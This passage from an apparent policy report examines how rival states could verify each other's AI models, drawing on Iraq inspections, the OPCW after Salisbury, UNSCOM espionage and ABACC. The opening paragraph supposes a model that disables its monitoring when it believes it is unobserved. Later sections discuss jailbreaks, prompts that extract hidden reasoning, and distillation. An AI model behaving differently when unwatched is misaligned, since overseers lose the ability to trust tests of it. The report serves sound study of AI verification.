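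State B's experts could reduce the need for trust by making a prediction before the test. They might predict that the model will switch off its monitoring in at least 30 of 100 runs if it believes nobody is watching, and in none if it believes somebody is. State A's engineers would then run the test themselves. If the prediction held, they would have to accept that the model behaves differently when it believes it is unwatched. They could still attribute this to a quirk of its training rather than an aim, and at present nobody could prove them wrong.

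### Iraq, 2002–03

The inspections before the Iraq war show how little a null result can sway a reader who is already nearly certain. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002. The IAEA looked for a nuclear programme, and a UN commission, UNMOVIC, looked for the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles.

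By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had made more than 550 unannounced inspections at about 350 sites in Iraq, according to a United Nations press release (2003). By 7 March, the IAEA had made 218 at 141 sites. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that day that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear ..." (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*).

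Nine days later the US vice president, Dick Cheney, told Meet the Press (2003) that "Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong". He said that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing. He was disputing the formula's detection rate and did not accuse ElBaradei of lying.

Cheney had made the argument before the inspectors returned. In an August 2002 speech (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*), he recalled that in 1995 UN inspectors had been about to declare Iraq's chemical weapons and longer-range missiles fully accounted for. Then Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and within days the inspectors were looking at boxes of weapons documents on a chicken farm. Cheney warned that new inspections might bring "false comfort". Colin Powell, the secretary of state, similarly told the Security Council that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from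 declaring that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

An official who believed all this had little reason to change his mind. Suppose he was 95 percent sure that Iraq had a programme and thought the inspectors had a 30 percent chance of finding it. After they found nothing, he would still be 93 percent sure. Even if he thought they had a 70 percent chance, he would be 85 percent sure. A government that started at 50 percent and accepted the 70 percent detection rate would fall to 23 percent. The ministers of France, Russia, China and Germany heard the same briefing on 7 March and took it as a reason to continue the inspections.

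The UN had made UNMOVIC's staff more independent of national governments than its predecessor's. This addressed doubts about the inspectors' honesty, which were mostly Iraq's, but not Cheney's doubts.

The formula doesn't fully excuse Washington, however, because repeated null results should steadily lower confidence. Ten separate searches, each with a 30 percent detection rate, should bring the official from 95 percent down to about 35 percent. The drop should be smaller if the same agency runs all ten, because its searches share blind spots. An official British review in 2004 expressed surprise that policymakers and intelligence agencies had not reassessed their intelligence in early 2003, as UNMOVIC kept finding little, according to an article archived by Global Policy Forum.

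Cheney's words suggest a further reason. When asked what would happen if Saddam handed over everything, he said Saddam would start again as soon as the world looked away. The only acceptable outcome he could think of was for Saddam to disarm completely and leave the country. No inspector's report could have met that demand. The United States also had a large army waiting in the region, and Syria's foreign minister complained to the Security Council that some people seemed to think the build-up itself justified a war.

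Iraq had given people reason for suspicion too. In the early 1990s it had lied to inspectors and destroyed weapons without witnesses, so nobody could later confirm how many it had destroyed. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that this history had made it almost impossible for Iraq to dispel the doubts, even with true information. It called "proving the negative" a recipe for "unending inspections". In the first three months after the inspectors returned, UNMOVIC asked 28 Iraqis for interviews without observers, and all refused. Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, later admitted that even he had privately suspected that Iraq still had banned weapons. An AI developer that had once deleted test records might find it equally hard to convince others that its later records were accurate.

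The inspectors did better with findings that others could check. UNMOVIC's experts judged that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq accepted that it had to destroy the missiles and had destroyed 34 of them by 7 March. Powell was pleased but asked how many more there were. The IAEA also examined papers that supposedly recorded an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. It compared their format and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded, with outside experts, that the papers were not authentic. Powell does not defend them in the United Nations summary of his reply.

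The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes was more like one about hidden aims. Everyone agreed that Iraq had tried to buy the tubes, but not on what they were for. Washington suspected that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA read the design documents and committee minutes and concluded that Iraq had been trying to copy a foreign rocket. Iraqi engineers had taken the tubes' precise dimensions from a few imported rockets, and kept adjusting those dimensions because their copies worked badly. Powell interpreted the same tolerances differently, answering that a European country had evidence that an unguided rocket would not need such precision.

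The United States invaded on 20 March and then searched the country itself. By September, Cheney had acknowledged that he was wrong to say before the war that Iraq had reconstituted nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, 2003). But he still called it "fallacious" to think the charge about weapons of mass destruction was baseless, and said Iraq would hardly have put signs on the buildings. By then, American-led teams had been free to search anywhere for months. State B's leaders might be just as slow to believe their own experts if they had already acted on the opposite view.

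Iraq was a defeated country that inspected nobody in return, so the case is a poor guide to how two equals would treat each other. It is more useful for understanding how officials interpret an unexpected null result.

### Salisbury, 2018

After a poisoning in Salisbury, Russia rejected the findings of a neutral body, the OPCW. On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, along with his daughter and a police officer. A British government laboratory identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the laboratory's identification.

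The OPCW gathered its own evidence rather than rely on Britain's word. According to its *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the team checked the three patients' identity documents, drew their blood, collected samples around the city and recorded who held each sample. It also took portions of the samples that British officials had collected, to compare the results. The laboratories the OPCW had chosen confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found that it was very pure. The public summary did not say who was responsible or name the chemical, which was named only in a classified report for member states.

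Moscow said it would not accept the findings on faith until Russian experts had access to the samples, according to DW's *Salisbury attack* (2018). Eight days before the OPCW reported, Russia had proposed a joint inquiry with Britain and promised to recognise the result of any investigation that included "mandatory participation of the Russian side". McLeish's *The Skripal case* recounts that the plan won only six votes in the OPCW's executive council. Canada called it a time-wasting attempt at "legal obfuscation". On its face, Russia's position was an argument for rival-state experts, because Russia would believe only its own people.

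Russia did have a point about how much the OPCW had shown. A statement circulated at the OSCE (2018), a European security body, evidently by the Russian delegation, noted that the OPCW's summary had "not a word about Russia". Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that four laboratories had agreed about the poison, then said that only Russia had the means, motive and record. Any competent laboratory with a sample could repeat the finding about the poison, but the claim about Russia was a judgement that drew on intelligence and on Russia's past behaviour. State B would make the same jump if it replayed a dangerous reply from State A's model and then announced that State A had deliberately built the danger in.

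Two days after the summary came out, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ, which he said Western armies had used and Russia had not. Russia asked why the OPCW had left this out, according to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*. The OPCW's head, Ahmet Uzumcu, explained that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample, PBS reported. The OPCW had prepared that sample for its routine quality checks. Switzerland told the executive council that its laboratory would not have written the words Lavrov quoted. Russia's foreign ministry called the OPCW's explanation "disputable" and demanded all the data, according to The Moscow Times. An AI auditor that plants flaws to check its own testers could face a similar dispute if somebody leaked only part of its records.

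None of this shows that Moscow doubted the chemistry. In December 2025, a British public inquiry concluded that President Vladimir Putin must have ordered the attack (Holden, 2025, *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says*, Reuters). It also found that the Novichok came from Russia (*Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*, Chemistry World). Russia denies involvement, but if the inquiry is right, Russian leaders knew what the poison was before the OPCW did and would have denied it whoever tested the samples. Even with full access to the samples, Russian experts would then probably have written a conflicting report. State A could do the same if it already knew that its model was dangerous.

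Britain seems to have understood that its real audience was other governments, not Moscow. Its delegation said in the UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting* that it had asked the OPCW to send the full report to every member state. The OPCW also published a summary at Britain's request, an unusual step meant to build trust, according to *Syria and Salisbury*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. The commentary argues that Russia was trying to destroy trust in the evidence altogether.

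It is hard to say how many governments the OPCW convinced. That spring, 27 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats, but most of the expulsions came before the OPCW reported, so those governments were acting on Britain's word and whatever intelligence it had shared. In December the UN General Assembly passed its annual resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention by 152 votes to 7, with 22 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. In earlier years the resolution had normally passed in committee without a vote, but governments had other reasons for how they voted this time, including the war in Syria.

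State B could more easily give those governments evidence of a flaw in a model. Britain could not give every country a sample of Skripal's blood, but State B can copy a transcript as often as it likes, and State A can invite anyone to watch the replay. However, State B would be unwise to send 190 governments a transcript that explains how to make a pathogen, so most of them would again have to rely on someone else's account of what it contained.

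## What each kind of tester could carry away

A transcript that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous wherever it ends up, and testers could take home much else. Before State A lets anyone test its models, it will want to know what each kind of tester could learn and how they could use it.

Bucknall and colleagues divide the risks of working with a rival on AI safety into four categories. The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about another sensitive technology, such as a power grid or a weapon. It could also give someone an opening to do deliberate harm, such as by planting a backdoor. They think cooperation on evaluations is unlikely to advance AI directly, because a test measures a model without improving it, although developers may work harder on whatever a test measures.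 They judge that the other three risks depend a good deal on what the testers examine and how closely they work with the host. These risks also depend on who the testers work for.

### Replies as training data

US officials currently complain most loudly about copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a better model's replies. The developer doesn't need the better model's weights, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains, so even testers with the lowest level of access would collect useful training data.

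The transcripts' usefulness for training a new model depends partly on how many there are. Twenty people who each typed 200 requests a day for 20 working days would collect 80,000 replies. That is far fewer than the millions of exchanges that American agencies allege one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, took from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. But red-teamers also automate their work, and a program that sent two requests a second would collect more than five million replies in 30 days. Many of those would be refusals, or answers to variations on a few forbidden questions, which would teach a new model little about writing software or doing mathematics. State A could cap the number of requests, but that would lower the detection rate.

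State B's companies may be able to get many of the same replies without a test. The agencies described fraudulent accounts and a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. If State A's developer already sells access to the model, a test adds to the leak mainly by offering what customers can't buy, such as an unreleased model, a version with its safeguards off, or the reasoning the developer hides. Unfortunately, a good tester most wants to see these same things.

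Testers can be hard to tell from copiers. The agencies described prompts that get a model to reconstruct, after answering, how it might have reached its answer, which can reveal reasoning the developer meant to keep hidden. A red-teamer who suspected a model of concealing its aims might well send the same prompt. The agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter the model's replies to suspected copiers without telling them. If State A did this to State B's experts, the experts would be testing a slightly different model from the one everyone else uses, and a null result would be weaker evidence than they thought.

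An international inspectorate has no model to train, so the replies are of little use to it. Auditors from a third country with its own AI industry might be tempted to pass them to a company at home. An individual auditor could also leave for a job at an AI company, but she would take what she remembered rather than five million replies.

### Attacks and methods

A working attack is much easier to carry away, because it may be a paragraph that someone can memorise. State B could use it against any system that runs on State A's model. State B's companies could also use it to get past the filters on the public version and collect replies that would otherwise be blocked. The attack loses most of its value once State A fixes the flaw, so the danger comes mainly from attacks that testers do not report.

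Neutral auditors have no dispute in which to use an attack they find, but they could sell it. Swiss Post offers up to 250,000 francs for a flaw in a voting system, and an intelligence agency might pay much more for one in a leading AI model. A fixed salary and a secrecy agreement provide only modest protection against an offer that large.

To find the upper limit of what a model can do, testers also use methods that draw out abilities it doesn't show by default. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Some developers now build the instruction into their models. Such methods can therefore also help a model's owner make it more useful, which is why Bucknall and colleagues consider them particularly sensitive. They add that a precise test of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants that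 ability a score to aim for.

For a fair test, State A may have to explain how its own engineers get the best results from the model. State B's experts could pass this on to their own developers the next day. Neutral auditors don't build models, but they might still pass the methods on. If they test State A's model in March and State B's in April, and State B watches them work, State B can learn what State A taught them. To prevent this, auditors would have to use a separate team for each country or stop using their best methods on the second country's model.

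### People and buildings

Testers who work on State A's premises find out who the important engineers are, which chips the developer uses and how carefully the guards check bags. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about the hardware's weaknesses and the security systems that protect it. An intelligence agency could use such details to recruit an engineer or plan a theft of the weights, which would probably harm State A more than any number of copied replies. Neutral auditors have no use for these details, but others might want to steal their notes.

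Governments worry about what visitors might see by accident. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), Duelfer, an American who was deputy head of a UN inspection body in Iraq, described an argument about a camera. The inspectors wanted to film the gate of a facility, but the camera's cable could run only about 150 feet and the gate was much further away, so they proposed a telephoto lens. The Iraqis objected that the lens would also show the area outside the facility, and offered to move the wall and the gate closer to the camera.

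State A could do something similar for less money by putting a copy of the model on separate machines, in a building where none of its engineers normally work. The testers would then see few people and little of the developer's network. They would still have to check that they had the right model.

### What the questions give away

Information also flows from the testers to the host. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing a model's ability to mount cyberattacks may require the partners to share sensitive information, whereas testing for false or biased statements would not. The testers may need detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure to judge how far an AI system threatens it.

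Suppose State B's biologists ask the model 40 questions about a pathogen. Thirty come from textbooks, and ten concern one awkward step in growing it. State A's engineers can infer that State B thinks this is the hard step. The biologists' marking of the answers could reveal even more. If they mark one set of instructions as workable and another as useless, State A learns which is correct, something State B may have needed years of secret research to find out.

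State B could hide its real questions among decoys, for example by including only ten real ones in a set of 1,000. Adaptive attacks would reveal the real ones, because testers return to requests that look promising. To keep them hidden, testers would have to pursue the decoys just as persistently. At 50 attempts per question, that would take 50,000 attempts, only 500 of them on real questions.

Some safety knowledge is fairly easy to share without revealing military secrets. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that these early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. It is harder to ask a question about a pathogen without revealing what the questioner knows about pathogens.

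Neutral auditors who write their questions from published research give away little because they know few secrets, but this also limits what they can find. State B could brief them privately, but they might then reveal what they were told, or State A might recognise State B's concerns in their questions. Secure test environments that keep the test data private may help a little. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of these, and a machine that returned only summary results would reveal even less.

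### Spies among the inspectors

The UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, a supposedly neutral body, are the best-known case of testers carrying away more than their task required.

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied heavily on secondees, experts whom governments lent while continuing to employ them. Duelfer was a secondee from the US State Department, which sent him in 1993, and he stayed until UNSCOM closed. He recalled that everyone treated the deputy's post as an American position and saw him as a link to Washington. This was useful to his first boss, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, because Duelfer could explain what American officials really wanted. When an interviewer asked whether "we" in one of his stories meant the Americans or UNSCOM,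 Duelfer replied, "I had a divided mind on this," then explained that UNSCOM had conducted the interview in his story.

Other countries lent people too. Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekéus in 1997, told TIME that at least 40 countries besides the United States had contributed. France, Britain and Russia all sent intelligence or weapons experts, and one of the Russians was a senior KGB officer who had served in New York. In 1997 Russia proposed that each permanent member of the Security Council have a deputy at UNSCOM. The Russian who made the proposal was nominally there in a personal capacity, but Duelfer thought he was clearly acting on instructions.

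UNSCOM began spying because Iraq was hiding weapons. In 1992 it asked governments for help, and the United States provided photographs from satellites and a U-2 spy plane. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and revealed that the units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam, so the inspectors decided to listen to those units' radios. Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners, according to TIME, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks.

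The British, who were deciphering the tapes, grew tired of thousands of hours of talk that was 99 percent useless. Butler and his colleagues also worried that the Iraqis might search an inspector and find the equipment. In March 1998 American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid automatic listening devices that sent what they picked up by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA) in Maryland. American officials then gave Butler and Duelfer the portions relevant to disarmament and kept other material for themselves, according to a Washington Post report cited in Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

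The story came out in January 1999, a few weeks after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages. It said that UNSCOM had asked for the help and that UN resolutions explicitly called for governments to provide it. Officials also blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard its leaders and its weapons. They admitted to TIME that the devices had recorded information that could help track Saddam's guards and identify bombing targets, but called the benefit modest. One suggested that American spies could not be expected to ignore what they heard.

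Other claims remained in dispute. The Washington Post and The Boston Globe, citing sources in the UN secretary-general's office, reported that the intelligence had helped Washington choose targets for the December bombing. Ritter alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992.

In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. In March 1999 The Washington Post, citing unnamed American officials, reported that the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer explains in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this was worse than the operation the administration had confirmed, because UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about it and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the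 State Department declined to comment directly. Butler, Ekéus and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, denied knowing about it.

The American defence has some force for the operation that Washington confirmed, because nobody could study how Iraq hid its weapons without also learning about Saddam's guards. AI testers would have a similar difficulty. To judge whether State A's model is hiding an ability, they may need to know how State A trained it, which competitors would also like to know. The defence would still do little to reassure a host, because Iraq had accepted weapons inspectors and a government preparing to bomb it had learned about more than weapons through them.

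UNSCOM's weakness was that it never had its own intelligence section and had to borrow people and equipment from governments that did. Neutral AI auditors who used attack software from State B would take a similar risk, since the program could secretly send copies of the model's replies elsewhere. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, addresses this kind of risk by allowing the observed country to inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. But inspecting an attack program would reveal the attacks.

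### Inspectors on the UN payroll

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. The panel was hardly hostile to UNSCOM, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and required its staff to be international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids from taking instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, also insisted that governments could give it intelligence but should not expect information in return.

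Critics complained that these rules kept experienced people out of UNMOVIC. Many weapons specialists work for governments, and some would not leave a secure career for a temporary UN contract. Blix kept some veterans of UNSCOM and trained new inspectors. It is hard to say how much expertise UNMOVIC lost in practice, because Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles that a more experienced team could have found.

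Borrowing experts didn't guarantee that UNSCOM had the right ones either. Duelfer admitted that it had no full-time biologist until 1994 and had been overlooking Iraq's biological weapons programme. When it finally turned to biology, it found that Iraq had acquired tons of growth media, which laboratories use to grow bacteria and legitimate users normally buy by the kilogram. A neutral AI auditor with one good biologist on its permanent staff might do better than one with 20 seconded software specialists.

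Blix's rule had a drawback too, because a government that receives nothing in return has less reason to share its best leads. In AI testing, the rule would also stop State B's engineers from checking the auditors' log of requests and replies.

A rule about staff also cannot prevent spying from outside. Blix said in 2004 that he suspected the Americans had bugged his office and home in New York before the war, though he had no proof.

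### A hire car in The Hague

There is better evidence of an attempt to spy on the OPCW. On 13 April 2018, the day after the OPCW published its summary on the Salisbury poisoning, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the organisation's headquarters in The Hague. The Dutch defence ministry revealed the case that October, saying the men had parked a hire car at the hotel next door with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The Dutch expelled them before they succeeded. The officers had also planned to travel to Switzerland, and the Dutch believed their target there was the Spiez laboratory, which tests samples for the OPCW. Russia denied that they were spying and called the visit routine.

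The OPCW's secrecy agreements would not have helped, since the plan did not require any staff member to break one. A neutral AI auditor would be at least as attractive a target, because its computers might hold working attacks on the most advanced models, and perhaps notes on the security of the buildings that house them.

A shared auditor also keeps many countries' secrets in one place. If it had a 5 percent chance of a serious break-in each year, it would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one in a decade. If it tested models from ten countries, a single thief might learn something about all ten. State B's experts would take secrets only from the country they visited, but their own government would almost certainly receive those secrets.

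The auditors can reduce this risk by leaving their records on the host's premises, as IAEA inspectors do with especially sensitive plant designs. They would then hold less that could be stolen, but would find it harder to prove their findings later. The host would have to keep the records somewhere that neither side could open alone.

### Hosts in 2026

Fear of leakage has grown sharply in the United States this year. In February OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that entities based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to do this (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). He also warned that the copiers could remove the original models' safeguards.

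The most detailed accusations came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The agencies said distillation was central to how these companies build models and had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web pointed out that they did not say Beijing directed it. None of the six responded to requests for comment.

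American officials don't seem to think copying alone will put China ahead. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported Kratsios' argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. Scott Bessent said on the day of the September advisory that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). If they are right, a cautious host should worry less about test transcripts than about the model's weights and the methods behind them. But a government that has just accused six companies of theft will find it politically difficult to give even the transcripts to testers from the same country.

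On 12 June Washington had gone further and ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

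On its face, the order treated a neutral tester from Singapore the same as a Chinese government scientist. The British staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, were foreign nationals too. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable, but the episode suggests that any agreement to let outsiders test closed American models would need an explicit exemption from export controls, so that Washington could not end a test halfway through with a single letter.

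The order also shows that a working attack can do a lot of damage even if nobody uses it. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, though it said the government's letter gave no details. The company said the attack amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find. If Anthropic's account is accurate, State B's experts could seriously disrupt State A's AI industry just by reporting a fairly minor flaw to State A's own government.

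Beijing rejected the September accusations the next day. The commerce ministry called them groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry denied wrongdoing in milder terms and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

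The two governments therefore disagree about whether training on replies from another company's model is wrong, so a testing agreement would have to state who may keep the replies, for how long, and whether anyone may train a model on them. A ban on misuse alone would leave each side to decide what counts as misuse. Beijing could accept such limits for testers without conceding that its companies had done anything improper. The dispute did not stop the talks. Twelve days after the advisory, Bessent announced that the AI dialogue was under way. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that later meetings could take up distillation.

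## Mixed teams and observers

A government that fears leaks from rival-state experts, but doubts that neutral auditors will try hard enough, may want both in one team. Governments have built mixed teams in at least four ways, which differ in who commands, who handles the equipment, who sees the raw results and who signs the report. In a model test, handling the equipment means sending the requests, and the raw results are the model's replies.

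### Brazilians in Argentina, Argentines in Brazil

Brazil and Argentina were once nuclear rivals, and both could enrich uranium. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites.

Marco Marzo, a Brazilian officer of ABACC, explained how it worked in a mid-1990s talk, transcribed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. Two members from each country sat on the governing commission. The top job alternated between the countries every year, and each technical department had one officer from each. The inspectors, about 70 at the time, had regular jobs in reactors, fuel plants and safeguards offices at home, and ABACC called them up for each trip. The governments suggested names, the commission approved a list, and ABACC's staff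 picked from it, trying to pair a specialist in nuclear accounting with someone who knew that kind of plant and would notice an undeclared change to its design.

The inspectors collect their instruments and seals from ABACC before a visit and write the report afterwards, according to ABACC's website. Staff at headquarters then check the figures. In Marzo's time, laboratories in Argentina and Brazil each analysed samples from the other country. In 2009 Brazilian experts made 58 visits to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors made 60 to Brazilian ones, according to the news agency IPS.

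ABACC's inspectors had much of the motive that makes rival-state experts attractive. Marzo said that inspectors were proud to represent their country and knew how bad it would be for them if the neighbour built a bomb. Inspections could still be a surprise, even though half of ABACC's staff came from the country under inspection. At a Brazilian enrichment plant on a navy base, inspectors could arrive unannounced, and the operator could delay them for two hours at most. Marzo's Argentine colleague would tell him that an inspection was likely within four weeks, and he learned nothing more until it was over.

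An operator once refused to give inspectors some information. ABACC faxed the four members of its commission, one of them told his foreign minister, and the minister told the president. The inspectors got their answer within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, where a problem might wait three months for the next Board meeting.

If States A and B copied ABACC, State B's experts would send the requests to State A's model and read every reply, but they would take orders from a joint agency. State A's staff at the agency would know a test was coming but not the questions. State B would have good reason to believe a null result. However, leakage would be nearly as bad as in an ordinary bilateral inspection, because inspectors return to their usual jobs, and one of State B's testers could be back at a State B AI company the following Monday. Crossing the samples, so that State B's biologists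 marked State A's transcripts, would make this worse.

ABACC is weak evidence about whether mixed teams can detect concealment, because nobody has shown that Brazil or Argentina was hiding anything for it to find. It was also created after relations between the two countries had improved. Argentine enrichment experts had already visited Brazil's centrifuge plant before ABACC existed, and Marzo admitted that he didn't know what would happen if relations went bad.

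The arrangement also includes a neutral party, the IAEA, which has inspected the same plants since 1994. Its agreement requires the IAEA and ABACC to reach independent conclusions without duplicating each other's work. Marzo found those two requirements hard to reconcile. Five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium. IAEA inspectors insisted on bringing their own measuring instruments from Vienna, but borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke.

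State C's auditors could take the IAEA's role. They would sit beside State B's experts, see the same replies from the model and write a separate report. Adding them would cost more and expose State A's secrets to more people, but other governments would have an account of the test from someone other than State B.

### An observer from the accusing state

In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state may send an observer but may not put anyone on the inspection team. The OPCW's inspectors take the samples and write the report. The accusing state names the observer in its request and pays for the observer's stay. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their work and findings. The observer may contact their embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations, which the inspectors need not follow.

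The host has considerable power over her. It should normally accept the proposed observer, but it may refuse, and the final report must then record the refusal. An observer who does get in sees only the parts of the site that the host grants her. (The accuser may choose someone from a third country, which could make a refusal harder to justify.)

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, has similar rules. Canada's law implementing the treaty, published by the Department of Justice Canada, defines an observer as someone Canada has accepted. The Attorney General's Chambers' *51. Observer*, part of another country's chemical weapons law, lets a government board exclude an observer by written notice.

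Suppose State C's auditors test State A's model while an expert from State B observes. State A could let her watch the model's replies as they appear, or keep her in a meeting room and let the auditors brief her every evening. Even from the briefings, she would learn how many requests the auditors sent, which dangers they tested and whether State A had interfered.

An observer could greatly change how State B interprets a null result. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, State B gave the neutral auditors a 0.7 chance of being honest, and their clean report left an 18 percent chance of a flaw. If the observer's account raises State B's estimate of the auditors' honesty to 0.95, the chance of a flaw falls to 13 percent. If her suggestions also raise the auditors' detection rate from 0.7 to 0.8, it falls to 9 percent, compared with 8 percent after a clean report from State B's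 own team. An observer who spent the week in the meeting room would hardly justify an estimate as high as 0.95.

Under the convention, a host may protect its secrets by covering sensitive equipment, logging off its computers, or limiting the chemical analysis to whether certain listed substances are present. It must then make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means. State A could similarly insist that the observer learn only whether each reply crossed an agreed danger threshold. These yes-or-no results would give State B's AI companies little useful information, but the observer would not be able to tell whether the auditors had judged a reply too leniently.

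OPCW inspectors must report how much access they received and whether it was enough for them to do their job. Model testers should do the same, because readers need this information to estimate the detection rate.

The convention's timetable would suit a model test badly. The host can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the disputed area, and the inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. Inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site during the wait, but State A could use that time to train its model to refuse more requests, which monitoring vehicles would not reveal. To detect such a change, the auditors would have to record the model's cryptographic fingerprint before the wait. A test-ban inspection can last up to 130 days if extended, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which is closer to the time an adaptive search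 needs.

Nobody knows how well the observer's role works in a real dispute. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considered what such a request would involve after the April 2018 chemical attack on Douma, and called it "uncharted territory". *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (Open Nuclear Network, 2024) reported that test-ban inspectors had at least rehearsed their procedures and would do so again in 2025.

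### Neutrals whom each side picks

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in 1953 is the only precedent here that put the United States and China on opposite sides. It barred both sides from bringing in extra troops or weapons and set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that they complied. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

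*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (US Forces Korea, 1953) defines neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. Czechoslovakia met that definition but was otherwise hardly neutral. According to The Korea Times (2013), it was North Korea's biggest donor after the Soviet Union and China, and a secret army unit prepared the Czechoslovak delegation.

The commission had 20 inspection teams, and each pair of countries supplied half the officers on every team. Ten teams watched ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and ten mobile teams were to investigate reported violations elsewhere. None of the teams had the right to examine the secret design of any weapon. Each team reported as a whole. Members could also submit individual reports, but the commission would treat these "as information only".

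The commission was formally required to investigate without delay if either side asked, but it had four members and no chairman with a casting vote. According to the British government's explanation in Hansard's *UN Commission North Korea Obstruction*, from the official record of the British Parliament, a two-two tie could stop a team from setting out. A team that did set out might not get proper access, and if it did, the Czechoslovak and Polish members could prevent an agreed report.

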